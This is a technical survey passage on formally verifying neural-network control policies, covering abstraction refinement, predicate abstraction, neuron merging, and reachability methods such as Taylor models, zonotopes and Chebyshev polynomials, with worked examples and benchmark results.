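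*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version for a horizontal collision avoidance system. That version divided part of the state space into 304,000 boxes and used a verifier to list the advisories the network could give in each. If the verifier couldn't confirm that the list matched the table, the safety net stored the box. The guarantee therefore covered every state in the boxes. Loose bounds made the safety net larger but, as with the recursion, didn't make the system unsafe.

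In their work on VerticalCAS and its horizontal counterpart, Christensen and colleagues instead test the network at every point on the table's grid. The best designs agreed with the table on at least 97% of the data. Storing the remaining errors makes the system correct at every grid point, and for VerticalCAS the system takes up less than a tenth of the original space. But this check doesn't cover the states between grid points, where the network could give a different advisory.

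Neither version bounds the probability of a collision, because a network that copies the table perfectly also copies the table's mistakes. The recursion takes much longer, but it measures the risk directly and doesn't require a trusted table.

### Progress since 2021

It is hard to tell how much a current method could tighten the bound of 0.0605. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reports that there are still no standard benchmarks for verification over many steps. It identifies scalability as the main obstacle, because the number of states to consider grows quickly when the policy acts repeatedly.

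Methods for single decisions have clearly become faster. The survey compares ways of finding the states in which a VerticalCAS network gives an unsafe output:

| Method | Share of the unsafe states found | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| *PREMAP* | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |

*PREMAP* was about 500 times as fast as the exact method. The last two methods use random sampling and were faster still, but they give only probabilistic guarantees. An action list built from their results could omit an action that the policy takes, which would make the bound on the probability of failure unsound. *PREMAP* avoids this problem by using sound linear bounds, but a verifier would still have to list the actions for the states that *PREMAP* leaves undecided.

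## Refining an abstraction from false counterexamples

The VerticalCAS analysis chose cells to split by general tests, such as whether the policy could take several actions there. It never checked whether a particular route to a collision could really happen. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which Edmund Clarke and colleagues introduced in 2000, does check this, and the result determines what to split next:

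1. Divide the system's states into groups. Allow a move from one group to another if at least one state in the first group can make it.
2. Search for a path from a group with a start state to a group with an unsafe state. If there is none, the system is safe, because every real path also appears as a path between groups.
3. Otherwise, replay the path in the real system. If it reaches an unsafe state, report a violation.
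4. If the replay fails, the path is a false counterexample. Split the group where it failed and return to step 2.

False counterexamples occur because a path between groups can enter a group at one state and leave it from another.

### Grouping states by predicates

Policy predicate abstraction adapts this idea to neural network policies. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) introduced it for systems whose state variables are whole numbers within fixed ranges. A predicate is a linear condition on the state, such as x ≥ 7 or x ≤ y. Two states belong to the same group if every predicate is either true for both or false for both. An action can move the system from group A to group B only if there is a state in A where the action is possible, the policy chooses it, and the result lies in B. Ordinary predicate abstraction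 does not require that the policy choose the action.

For example, an agent stands on a line of positions numbered 0 to 9, with a pit at 8 and 9. "Right" moves it two positions and "left" moves it one. The policy chooses "left" at positions 0 to 4 and "right" from 5 upwards. The policy is safe if the agent starts at 4, because it walks to 0 and stays there, but from position 5 it would walk into the pit.

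We start with the single predicate x ≥ 8:

1. The groups are 0–7 and 8–9. The policy goes right at 6, which leads to 8, so there is a path into the pit with one "right". In the replay, going right from 4 leads only to 6. The path is false because the transition it needs doesn't exist at the agent's actual position. Being at 8 or above after a "right" requires x + 2 ≥ 8 beforehand, so the new predicate is x ≥ 6.
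2. The groups are 0–5, 6–7 and 8–9. The policy goes right at 5 and at 7, so there is a path with two "rights". This time the replay finds real transitions, from 4 to 6 to 8, but the policy goes left at 4. The path is false because the policy chooses another action. The new predicate, x ≥ 5, separates position 4 from position 5, where the policy does go right.
3. The groups are 0–4, 5, 6–7 and 8–9. The policy goes left throughout the first group, so the agent never leaves it, and the proof is complete.

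Ordinary predicate abstraction could never prove this, because an agent that goes right twice from position 4 really does fall into the pit.

In 2022 the researchers still picked the predicates by hand. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann automated the choice in 2023 in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, using the two rules in the example. The condition from round 1 is a weakest precondition, the weakest requirement on a state that guarantees a given result after an action. The rule from round 2 is called witness splitting because it separates the state in the replay from a "witness", a state where the policy takes the required action. If the replay fails later in the path, the tool also propagates the new condition back through the earlier actions.

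The replay checks only one real path, so it can miss a genuine violation that begins at another start state. This may waste a round, but it can't produce a wrong verdict, because the tool reports "unsafe" only when the policy itself follows the whole path. Each round also separates at least two states that had been in the same group, so with finitely many states the loop eventually ends with the right answer.

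### Where the time goes

For each possible move between groups, a solver has to decide whether a suitable state exists. This is difficult because every ReLU neuron in the network adds two cases. In the 2022 tests, the general-purpose solver Z3 rarely finished these queries on its own.

The researchers got much better results by letting the state variables take fractional values and using Marabou, a solver designed for ReLU networks. If Marabou finds no solution, there is no whole-number solution either. If it returns a fractional value such as x = 2.5, the tool tries again, once with x ≤ 2 and once with x ≥ 3.

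Checking the policy during a replay takes little time, because the tool only needs to run the network on each state. Bounded model checking encodes a whole path as one query, so it needs a copy of the network for every step. In the 2022 tests, bounded model checking could rule out violations only within the first few steps of most problems.

With too few predicates, the groups are large and the network queries are hard, but adding too many makes the number of groups grow exponentially.

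### Results when any outcome is possible

The main benchmarks are three planning problems. In Blocksworld, the policy rearranges stacks of blocks and must not put too many on the table. In the 8-puzzle, it slides numbered tiles and must avoid certain arrangements. In Transport, a truck carries packages over a bridge with a weight limit. Moves can fail in Blocksworld and the 8-puzzle, and the analysis allows for this at every step. Each policy is a network with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons.

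With predicates chosen by hand, the 2022 method proved Blocksworld policies safe for six and eight blocks. For a fourth problem, a small car-racing track, it proved nothing until the predicates distinguished every state. Enumerating the reachable states instead took less than a second per policy on that track, but ran out of memory on all the other problems.

The 2023 tool found its own predicates. The table shows its results with a limit of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory per policy.

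| Problem | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Time when solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 6 | 0 | 0 | 9–25,082 s |
| 6 blocks | 5 | 0 | 1 | 255–5,934 s |
| 8 blocks | 1 | 1 | 4 | 169–29,156 s |
| 8-puzzle | 2 | 2 | 2 | 281–42,286 s |
| Transport | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1–64 s |

The new tool solved 20 of the 27 cases. nuXmv, a leading general-purpose model checker, proved none of the policies safe, but it found all six violations, three of them much faster than the new tool did. The new tool solved seven fewer cases without the rule that made it explore the groups most similar to unsafe states first.

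The proofs that the two 8-puzzle policies were safe are correct, but those policies avoided danger only by getting stuck. In these experiments, a policy could choose an impossible action, which ended the run. When Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024), in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, restricted the same policies to possible actions, both turned out to be unsafe. Verification with this restriction can also take much longer, with the time for one six-block policy rising from 98 to 22,756 seconds.

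Running times also vary a lot by chance, so a small difference between two single runs is weak evidence that one method is faster. Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, in *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, tried to improve witness splitting by using only the variables that matter to the policy's decision. They ran each method ten times on 18 problems, with different random seeds, and no method was consistently best. On half of the problems, choosing predicates at random gave times of the same order of magnitude as the best method.

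### From paths to probabilities

The most recent version, *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026), handles actions with random outcomes. It bounds the highest probability of failure from any start state over any number of steps, whereas the VerticalCAS bound covered only 40 steps.

A counterexample is now a set of paths whose probabilities add up to more than the limit on the probability of failure. Such a set can be a false counterexample even when every path in it is real. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and two paths each have probability 0.3, but one is possible only from start state A and the other only from start state B. No start state then has a failure probability of 0.6, so the tool adds predicates that separate A from B. As before, it checks the transitions first and the policy's choices second, because the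 policy checks take longer.

By moving the limit up and down, the tool also produces a lower and an upper bound on the probability. The researchers changed the benchmarks so that blocks, tiles and packages could move or drop at random in dangerous ways. They then ran the tool on 32 cases, again with 12 hours and 4 GB for each. It finished 16:

- In six cases, all from Blocksworld, it found the probability to within 0.04. A policy for four blocks with layers of 16 neurons had a failure probability between 0.37 and 0.41, which took 18 seconds to establish. For six blocks and 32 neurons, the range was 0.27 to 0.30 and took about four hours.
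- In the other ten, the probability was at least 0.95, so the policy almost always fails from its worst start state.

Ten of the 16 unfinished cases, including every Transport case, ended with a range of 0.1 to 1, which gives little information. In eight of the 32 cases, the tool had to collect more than 10,000 paths for a single counterexample, and six of those ran out of time or memory.

Five general probabilistic model checkers were also tested, but only Storm solved any cases. It solved one in 180 seconds, and the new tool solved the same case in under 80.

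*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* extends the approach from neural networks to policies made of decision trees by using a different solver.

### Merging neurons

The same loop can simplify the network instead of the state space. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) merges neurons to get a smaller network whose output is never lower than the original's. If the smaller network's output stays below a limit, so does the original's. If the smaller network exceeds the limit on some input, the verifier runs the original network on that input. If the original stays below the limit, the counterexample is false, and the verifier separates some of the merged neurons.

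Neurons can be merged safely only if they affect the output in the same way. The method therefore first replaces each neuron with up to four copies. Each copy's outgoing weights all have the same sign, and raising its value either always raises the output or always lowers it. When the method merges two neurons that raise the output, it keeps the larger of each pair of incoming weights and adds the outgoing weights.

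*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which merging neurons only wastes time. For positive x, a network's two hidden neurons output 10x and x, and its final output is 3 × 10x + 4 × x = 34x. Merging the neurons changes the final output to (3 + 4) × 10x = 70x. The property to verify is that the output stays at or below 800 for x between 20 and 21. The original network satisfies it, with a maximum of 714, but the merged network outputs 1,400 at x = 20. Fixing this error means separating the two neurons, which restores the original network.

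Cohen and colleagues address this by also adjusting the limit. The merged network's output is at least 1,400 and the original's is at most 714, so the merged output is always at least 686 higher. The verifier can therefore raise the merged network's limit by 686, to 1,486. The merged network's maximum output is 70 × 21 = 1,470, which is below the new limit, so the verifier proves the property without separating anything.

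Elboher and colleagues tested merging with Marabou on the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 20 hours per query:

| Queries | Solved with merging | Solved without | Median time with merging | Median time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 safety properties | 58 | 35 | 1,045 s | 63,671 s |
| 900 tests with small input changes | 805 | 893 | 0.026 s | 15.07 s |

The medians cover only the queries that both versions solved. Merging made most queries much faster, but on the second set it also caused more timeouts. Merging as many neurons as possible at the start almost always worked better than stopping early to keep the network accurate, even though it can require more rounds.

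Later work changed which neurons to merge. *Abstraction and Refinement (2022)* uses new rules for merging and separating neurons and speeds up two exact verifiers, particularly on difficult problems. The version of CORA in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (2025)* merges neurons with similar bounds. *Explaining, Fast and Slow (2025)* uses merged networks to find which inputs are enough to guarantee a network's decision.

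### Counterexamples or geometric splitting

The planning experiments suggest that refinement from counterexamples is the better choice when the state has many variables and safety depends on only a few distinctions between states, although they don't include a direct comparison with geometric splitting. The 2023 tool proved six-block policies safe with about 40 predicates, even though there were too many reachable states to list. It also analyzes only what the policy can reach from the given start states, so it can ignore bad decisions elsewhere. But a new set of start states requires a new analysis, whereas the VerticalCAS method gives a bound for every cell.

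When the state is continuous, refinement from counterexamples may never finish, so geometric splitting is safer. Suppose the agent on the line can stand at any real-numbered position, and the solver's witnesses are 5.5, 5.25, 5.125 and so on. Each cut removes one witness but leaves the next in the same group as position 4. Repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 8 soon gives a piece from 4 to 5, and below 5 the policy always goes left. Cutting halfway between position 4 and the first witness would also work here, but on the planning problems this was usually slower than cutting at the witness. In continuous control, some verifiers combine the two ideas by splitting boxes only where a reachable set touches a safety constraint.

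With finitely many states, the loop is guaranteed to end, but that guarantee may have little practical value. If safety depends on the exact value of every variable, as on the racing track, refinement continues until each state has its own group. The 2023 tool rarely succeeded with more than about 80 predicates. When it ran out of time, it gave no partial proof, whereas geometric splitting keeps every piece it has proved. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies (2023)* notes another limitation, which is that policy predicate abstraction needs a formal model of the system as well as the network's weights.

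## Carrying the bounds through repeated control steps

A policy with continuous actions has to keep the system safe over many steps. To prove that it does, a verifier follows the reachable set, which contains every state the system could be in at a given time. Most digital controllers read the state at fixed times and hold the action constant in between, so the calculation is a loop:

1. Bound the policy's action over the current set of states.
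2. Bound where the system can go before the next reading, with the action constant.
3. Start again from the set at the end of that period.

If none of the sets touches the unsafe region, the system is safe up to the last step. But any looseness in one pass carries over into the next, so a bound that works well for a single step can be too loose to be useful after five.

### Losing the link between state and action

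Suppose the state is a single number x, the next state is x + u, and the policy is u = −0.5x, so each step halves x. If x starts between −1 and 1, then u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A verifier that keeps only these two intervals must allow for x = 1 together with u = 0.5, although the policy gives u = −0.5 there. Its interval for the next state runs from −1.5 to 1.5, and the interval grows by a factor of 1.5 with each step.

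A second verifier uses a description of the policy that is less accurate but depends on the state. It bounds u to within 0.05 of −0.5x. The next state is then within 0.05 of 0.5x, so a radius of r becomes 0.5r + 0.05.

| Steps | True radius | Interval for u | u within 0.05 of −0.5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.325 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 3.375 | 0.213 |
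| 5 | 0.031 | 7.6 | 0.128 |

The second radius settles near 0.1, but the first keeps growing, even though the interval for u was exact at the first step. This is known in the literature as loss of dependency.

Splitting the starting set only delays the problem. If the verifier cuts the set into 100 pieces, each piece starts with a radius of 0.01, but its bound still grows by a factor of 1.5 per step. After 20 steps, the bound on each piece has a radius of about 33, while the true set has shrunk to about a millionth of its original size.

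### The wrapping effect

The bounds can also loosen when the verifier has an exact model of each step. Suppose the state is a point in the plane, each step rotates it by 45 degrees about the origin, and the starting set is a square centred there. After one step the square stands on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide. If the verifier keeps only this box, the next step rotates the box's empty corners too, and the new box is wider by another factor of √2. After eight steps the true set is back to the original square, but the computed set is 16 times as wide.

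Drawing a new box around a rotated set at each step widens the bounds, which is called the wrapping effect. Systems that oscillate, such as a swinging pendulum, are prone to it because their position and velocity rise and fall in turn. Shorter time steps can make it worse. If a square rotates through a full circle in 80 steps of 4.5 degrees, with a new box drawn each time, the final box is about 335 times as wide as the original square.

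### Bounds that are linear in the state

CROWN bounds the policy's action with linear functions of the state, which keeps the link between the two. The verifier substitutes these bounds into the equation for the next state before it minimises or maximises over the region. If the next state is x + u, its upper bound is x plus the upper linear bound on u, and the two terms in x can cancel. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) formulates the search for bounds on the next state as a convex optimisation problem. It also gives a backward method, which finds starting states guaranteed to lead to a given target set.

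The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) treats the policy and the system's equations as one large function and bounds its output directly. This handles the first example well. But the result is a box, with an upper and a lower limit for each state variable, so repeating the calculation at each step still causes the wrapping effect.

Zonotopes can follow the rotating square without growing, because the verifier can rotate the vectors that define them. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) use zonotopes for nonlinear systems in *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control*. They approximate the system by a linear model around a planned path and carry the model's error forward as zonotopes. The standard bound on this error applies interval arithmetic to second derivatives, which itself suffers from dependency and wrapping.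 They evaluate many of these derivatives over a smaller part of the region and prove that their bound is never looser than the standard one. The method can plan for systems with up to 168 state variables.

However, each step adds new error vectors to a zonotope. A tool that follows a system for many steps eventually has to merge some of these vectors into a simpler shape, which brings back some wrapping.

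### Computing several steps together

Two 45-degree rotations make one 90-degree rotation, which maps the square onto itself. A verifier therefore gets the exact set if it computes both steps in one calculation and only then encloses the result in a box. This method is called symbolic propagation. Concrete propagation instead computes each step from the previous enclosure alone.

In the extreme case, the verifier computes the set at the final step directly from the starting set. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) calls this one-shot reachability. This method avoids all the intermediate boxes, but the calculation contains a copy of the policy for every step. With 50 unstable neurons per step, a ten-step calculation has 500, and an exact solver may have to consider up to 2^500 cases. Many tools therefore join only a few steps at a time, and Sidrane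 and Tumova automate the choice of which steps to join.

Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *OVERT*, make this practical for systems whose own equations are nonlinear. Their method first breaks each equation into simple operations. For example, sin(x² + y − log z) becomes:

- v₁ = x²
- v₂ = log z
- v₃ = v₁ + y − v₂
- v₄ = sin v₃

The third line is already linear. In the other three, OVERT replaces the curve with an upper and a lower bound, each made of straight segments. This works only for functions of one variable, so to handle a product of two variables, OVERT shifts both to be positive and then uses the identity xy = exp(log x + log y).

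A ReLU policy is made of linear pieces too, so a mixed-integer program can encode the whole loop without approximating the policy. The program can cover several steps and either bound the states or search directly for a path to an unsafe state. If the solver finds no such path, the system is safe for that number of steps. If it finds one, the path may be a false counterexample that stays between the upper and lower bounds but doesn't follow the function they bound.

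The segments are valid only over a given range of each variable, so the verifier needs a rough range for every step before it can build the program. OVERT combines concrete and symbolic sets to keep the calculation manageable. Sidrane and colleagues note that splitting the starting set into cells also reduces wrapping, but the number of cells grows quickly with the number of state variables. Their own method scales at most linearly with the number of state variables, apart from that number's indirect effect on how hard the program is to solve.

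### Taylor models

A Taylor model describes each state variable as a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval, called the remainder, that covers the error. In the first example, the state after five steps is 0.031x₀ ± 0.097, where x₀ is the starting state. The polynomial part preserves the dependence on x₀ through all five steps.

Taylor models lose precision mainly through the remainder. To multiply two Taylor models p + I and q + J, the verifier keeps the low-degree terms of pq as the new polynomial. It puts pJ, qI, IJ and the higher-degree terms of pq into the new remainder. Nothing is known about where in the remainder the true value lies, so the remainder suffers from both lost dependency and wrapping. Once the remainder dominates the polynomial, the method is no better than interval arithmetic.

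Verisig 2.0 passes Taylor models through the policy layer by layer, replacing each neuron's activation function with a Taylor polynomial. This requires differentiable activation functions, so the tool handles tanh and the sigmoid but not ReLU. To limit the remainders, it uses shrink wrapping, which enlarges the polynomial part until it also covers the remainder, then sets the remainder to zero. According to *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026), the box version of shrink wrapping helps only in systems with few variables and tends to add significant error in larger ones. That paper analyses controllers that solve an optimisation problem at every step, and its method shrink-wraps the physical variables separately from the controller's internal ones.

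In *POLAR*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021) tested Verisig 2.0 on a quadrotor with 12 state variables. By the fourth control step, the remainders of the policy's outputs had reached 10^15. Their own tool, POLAR, which makes two changes to the standard method, completed all 50 steps.

The first is to offer each neuron a choice of polynomials. A Bernstein polynomial is a weighted average of a function's values at evenly spaced points, with weights that depend on the input. It needs no derivatives, so it works for ReLU. For inputs from −1 to 1, the Bernstein polynomial of degree 2 for ReLU(z) is 0.25(z + 1)². It is never below ReLU, and the largest gap between them is 0.25, at z = 0. Lowering the polynomial by 0.125 gives a remainder of ±0.125, half the ±0.25 of the zonotope in the earlier example.

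To approximate a neuron, POLAR tries both a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial and compares the results after substituting a Taylor model for the input. The polynomial with the smaller error on the neuron itself can have the larger error after this substitution. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the remainders of two polynomials for the sigmoid have widths of 0.00027 and 0.00048 before the substitution, and 0.094 and 0.051 after it.

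The second change is the symbolic remainder. When a layer applies a matrix to a remainder, POLAR stores the interval and the matrix instead of enclosing the result in a new box. At the next layer, it multiplies the stored matrix by that layer's matrix, just as two rotations of the square combine into one. The work then grows quadratically with the number of layers instead of linearly.

The table shows the width of the remainder for one state variable of the quadrotor after 50 steps, with polynomials of degree 4.

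| Radius of starting set | Taylor models only | With Bernstein | With symbolic remainders | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0016 | 0.0015 | 0.00019 | 0.00019 |
| 0.2 | 0.0050 | 0.0047 | 0.00092 | 0.00081 |
| 0.4 | failed | failed | failed | 0.037 |

Symbolic remainders made much more difference than Bernstein polynomials, but the analysis needed both for the largest starting set. In that run, POLAR used the Bernstein option for only about 3% of neurons. For a radius of 0.2, the analysis took 396 seconds with both changes and 761 with neither, because tighter sets are easier to process, which saved more time than the extra bookkeeping added.

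Doubling the radius from 0.2 to 0.4 made the remainder about 46 times as wide. Splitting the starting set should therefore tighten the bounds a lot, but halving it along all 12 variables would produce 4,096 pieces.

*ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) had earlier used Bernstein polynomials to approximate the whole policy at once. It runs the policy at a grid of states and builds one polynomial from the results. To bound the error, it compares the polynomial with the policy at sample points and adds an allowance for how much the difference could change between those points. The bound is sound despite the sampling because the tool uses an upper limit on how fast both functions can change.

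This approach works for almost any activation function and for networks that mix several. But a polynomial of degree 3 in each variable needs 16 grid points for two state variables and nearly 17 million for 12. Passing a Taylor model through the layers avoids this growth. More recently, *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) avoids it by using CROWN to bound the policy. It writes CROWN's linear bounds as a Taylor model, then uses Taylor models to follow the system until the next control step.

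### Polynomial zonotopes

Zonotopes work well for neural networks, and Taylor models work well for the differential equations that describe the physical system. According to *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, converting between the two loses dependencies in every control cycle, and the accumulated error quickly makes the result useless. The paper presents a way to chain the two methods that reduces this loss.

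*Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) uses one representation throughout. In the first example, we can write the state as x = α and the action as u = −0.5α + 0.05β, where α and β lie between −1 and 1. Their sum is 0.5α + 0.05β, which has a radius of 0.55. If the verifier replaced α in the action with a new coefficient γ, the sum would be α − 0.5γ + 0.05β, with a radius of 1.55. The method therefore keeps the coefficients shared between the state and the action when it combines them.

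A polynomial zonotope can describe curved relationships between the state and the action, as well as the linear ones that an ordinary zonotope can describe. For example, if the state x ranges from -1 to 1 and the action is x², the possible pairs of state and action form the curve (x, x²). Any convex set that contains this curve must also contain the point (0, 1), even though the policy never takes action 1 in state 0.

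Kochdumper and colleagues added the method to CORA and tested it on published control problems. It was significantly faster than every other tool on all but two of them. They attribute this partly to polynomial zonotopes, which store errors in a zonotope that grows more slowly than the box a Taylor model uses. However, the method failed to verify one small system with a tanh policy, which POLAR verified in three seconds.

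### Hybrid zonotopes

Hybrid zonotopes can exactly represent the reachable set when the physical system is linear and the policy is a ReLU network. Some of their coefficients must be −1 or 1, and linear equations can constrain the coefficients. Each binary coefficient acts like the variable in a mixed-integer program that indicates whether a neuron is active.

The exact representation grows with every control step. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) uses four continuous coefficients, one binary coefficient and three equations for each neuron. A policy with 50 neurons therefore adds 500 binary coefficients over ten steps. Computing the set is fairly easy, but checking whether it touches the unsafe region means solving a mixed-integer problem with all of those binary coefficients.

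*Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022) reduces the number of binary coefficients by letting some of them take any value between −1 and 1. For a single ReLU neuron, this gives the triangle relaxation. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, set a fixed limit on the number of binary coefficients and rank the unstable neurons by the area of their triangles, which is u|l|/2 for a neuron whose input ranges from l to u. They keep the neurons with the largest triangles exact and relax the others.

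For the saturating policy, the areas are 0.5 and 0.375. With a limit of one binary coefficient, the first neuron stays exact and the output bound is [−0.25, 0.5]. Its width is 0.75, halfway between the widths of the linear program's bound, [−0.25, 0.75], and the exact range, [0, 0.5]. Keeping the second neuron exact instead would give [0, 0.75], which has the same width, so the ranking by area is a rule of thumb.

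Zhang and Xu study recurrent networks, which have an internal memory, and use them for both the policy and the physical system. Their method stores each starting state together with the state it leads to after t steps. This preserves the link between the two states over the whole period and lets the verifier trace an unsafe state back to the starting states that lead to it.

### Taylor or Chebyshev polynomials

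Most tools for smooth systems rely on Taylor polynomials. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) proves that relying on them limits how large a set the tools can handle. The limit matters most for gates, which are smooth switches between two modes of control. One of the paper's test systems has damping 0.2 + 1.3σ(x/τ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid. The damping rises from 0.2 to 1.5 as x passes through 0, and a smaller τ makes the change sharper.

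A Taylor polynomial copies a function's value and derivatives at one point, the centre of the set. It gets better with increasing degree only up to a certain distance d from that point. To find d, we have to treat x as a complex number and look for the nearest point where the function becomes infinite. For the gate, this happens when e^(−x/τ) = −1, and the nearest solutions are x = ±iπτ. If the centre of the set is a distance m from the switch, then

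d = √(m² + π²τ²).

Suppose the verifier accepts an error of at most t, which is less than 1. For a polynomial of high degree N, the largest half-width it can handle is approximately

d × t^(1/N).

This limit is always less than d. On wider sets, raising the degree eventually increases the error. The limit is smallest when the set is centred on the switch, where d = πτ, so halving τ also halves the limit. Xie and Alanwar checked the formula for a gate with τ = 1 and t = 0.000001. The measured limit was 2.2 times the formula's value at degree 4, but the two agreed to within 2% at degree 32.

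A Chebyshev polynomial matches the function at points spread across the whole set. Its error depends on an ellipse in the complex plane that has its foci at the two ends of the set and must not contain any point where the function is infinite. The gate is never infinite at a real number, so a thin enough ellipse always avoids these points, whereas a circle around the centre has to grow with the set and eventually reaches them. The error therefore shrinks as the degree increases, whatever the width of the set, but the degree needed grows roughly in proportion to the width.

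The table shows the largest error for σ(x) with x between −4 and 4. Here d is π, so the set is slightly too wide for Taylor polynomials.

| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 5.8 × 10^−11 |
| 64 | 1.6 million | 0.010 | 5.2 × 10^−14 |

Bernstein polynomials have no such limit either, but they improve slowly.

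Xie and Alanwar compared the polynomials in a control loop by building two versions of a polynomial zonotope verifier that differed only in which type of polynomial they used. With degree-4 polynomials, they looked for the largest starting set that each version could follow to the end. The second column shows how many times wider this set was with Chebyshev polynomials.

| System | Ratio of widths |
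|---|---|
| Oscillating cart with a sigmoid or tanh policy | 1.25–1.67 |
| Damping of the form 1/(1 + x²) | 1.11–1.22 |
| Gated damping | 1.09–1.16 |
| Pendulum | 1.07–1.16 |
| Adaptive cruise control with a tanh policy | 1.05 |
| Orbit around a planet | 1.02 |
| Systems with polynomial equations | 1 |

These gains are much smaller than the previous table might suggest. One reason is the wrapping effect, which arises because both versions put the remainders in a new box at every step. With gated damping and polynomials of degree 8 or more, the true sets stayed narrow and eventually shrank to a point, but both versions' sets exploded once the box was about 1 wide. The gains also depend on how carefully the verifier bounds the Taylor error. The ratios were 1.33 to 1.38 in the first experiments but fell to between 1.09 and 1.22 when Xie and Alanwar gave the Taylor version tighter remainders.

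Even a small gain can change the result. For one starting set with gated damping, the Taylor version lost its bound at step 21 and returned "undecided", while the Chebyshev version proved that the system stayed within its limits for all 100 steps and ended near the target. These proofs cover a discrete-time model of the system, and extending them to continuous motion would add the same kind of error bound to both versions.

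An engineer could instead keep the Taylor polynomials and split the starting set. Xie and Alanwar measured the work this takes for the system with 1/(1 + x²) damping, splitting each set only along its widest side. A "run" means following one set through the whole loop, even if that set later needs splitting.

| Starting set (relative size) | Taylor | Chebyshev | Ratio of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.1 | 2 pieces, 3 runs | 1 piece, 1 run | 3 |
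| 12.2 | 3 pieces, 5 runs | 2 pieces, 3 runs | 1.7 |
| 14.2 | 4 pieces, 7 runs | 3 pieces, 5 runs | 1.4 |

So splitting is a workable substitute here. It could take much more computation if the set were too wide in several directions, because each of those directions could double the number of pieces.

The choice of polynomial often hardly matters. On standard benchmarks with their published starting sets, the Taylor and Chebyshev versions gave bounds that agreed to eight digits. The bounds began to differ only when Xie and Alanwar enlarged the sets. For the oscillating cart with a sigmoid policy, the Taylor version failed at about 76 times the published width and the Chebyshev version at about 102 times.

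If the system's equations are polynomials, neither the Taylor nor the Chebyshev version has to approximate them, and the two gave identical results in 280 paired runs. Sines, cosines and exponentials are finite at every complex number, so Taylor polynomials have no width limit for them, and switching to Chebyshev can at most double the width. ReLU has a corner rather than a point where it becomes infinite, so Chebyshev has no theoretical advantage for it, and the two versions performed equally well in a control loop with a ReLU policy.

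## Deciding where to spend computation along a trajectory

Joining control steps and splitting the starting set can each make a proof succeed when a better polynomial can't, but doing either everywhere usually takes too much computation. Adaptive methods for control loops choose where to do the extra work.

### Choosing how many steps to join

In OVERT, the engineer sets a schedule of jump lengths by hand. Sidrane and colleagues give the example [5, 10, 5], for which the verifier computes a symbolic set at steps 5, 15 and 20, each directly from the one before. It uses quick one-step calculations for the steps in between. Good jump lengths depend on the system and the policy, so finding them takes trial runs.

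TTT, the method of Sidrane and Tumova, replaces the schedule with a time budget. It has two phases:

1. **Search.** Compute the set at step 1 from the starting set, then the set at step 2 directly from the starting set, then step 3, and so on, until a longer calculation looks too expensive.
2. **Jump.** Continue from the last set to the end in jumps of about the length reached.

The search repeats a lot of work, but it makes the early sets as tight as the bounding method allows, which matters because early errors have the most time to grow. TTT also evens out the jumps. If it can compute at most 10 steps at once and 15 remain, it jumps 8 and then 7, because a jump of 10 followed by one of 5 could leave the final set loose.

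To decide when to stop searching, TTT divides the time of each calculation by the number of steps it joined, and keeps the highest result so far, t. With n steps in the whole problem and b seconds left, it continues the search only if

n × t < b.

The current depth k doesn't appear because it cancels. A search of k + 1 steps should take (k + 1)t seconds, and jumping through the other n − k − 1 steps should take (n − k − 1)t seconds, for a total of nt.

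TTT's estimate assumes that time grows in proportion to the number of steps joined, but the time to solve a mixed-integer program can grow exponentially. Suppose there are 20 steps and 100 seconds, and each extra step triples the time. The first three calculations take 1, 3 and 9 seconds, so t is 3. TTT estimates that it needs 60 more seconds and has 87, so it tries four steps. That takes 27 seconds and ends the search with 60 seconds left, but the other 16 steps need four more jumps of about 27 seconds each, or 108 seconds in total.

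TTT limits such overruns by stopping the solver early, accepting a looser bound and shortening the next jumps. But it can't stop the solver until there is a reasonable bound, so it can still exceed the budget.

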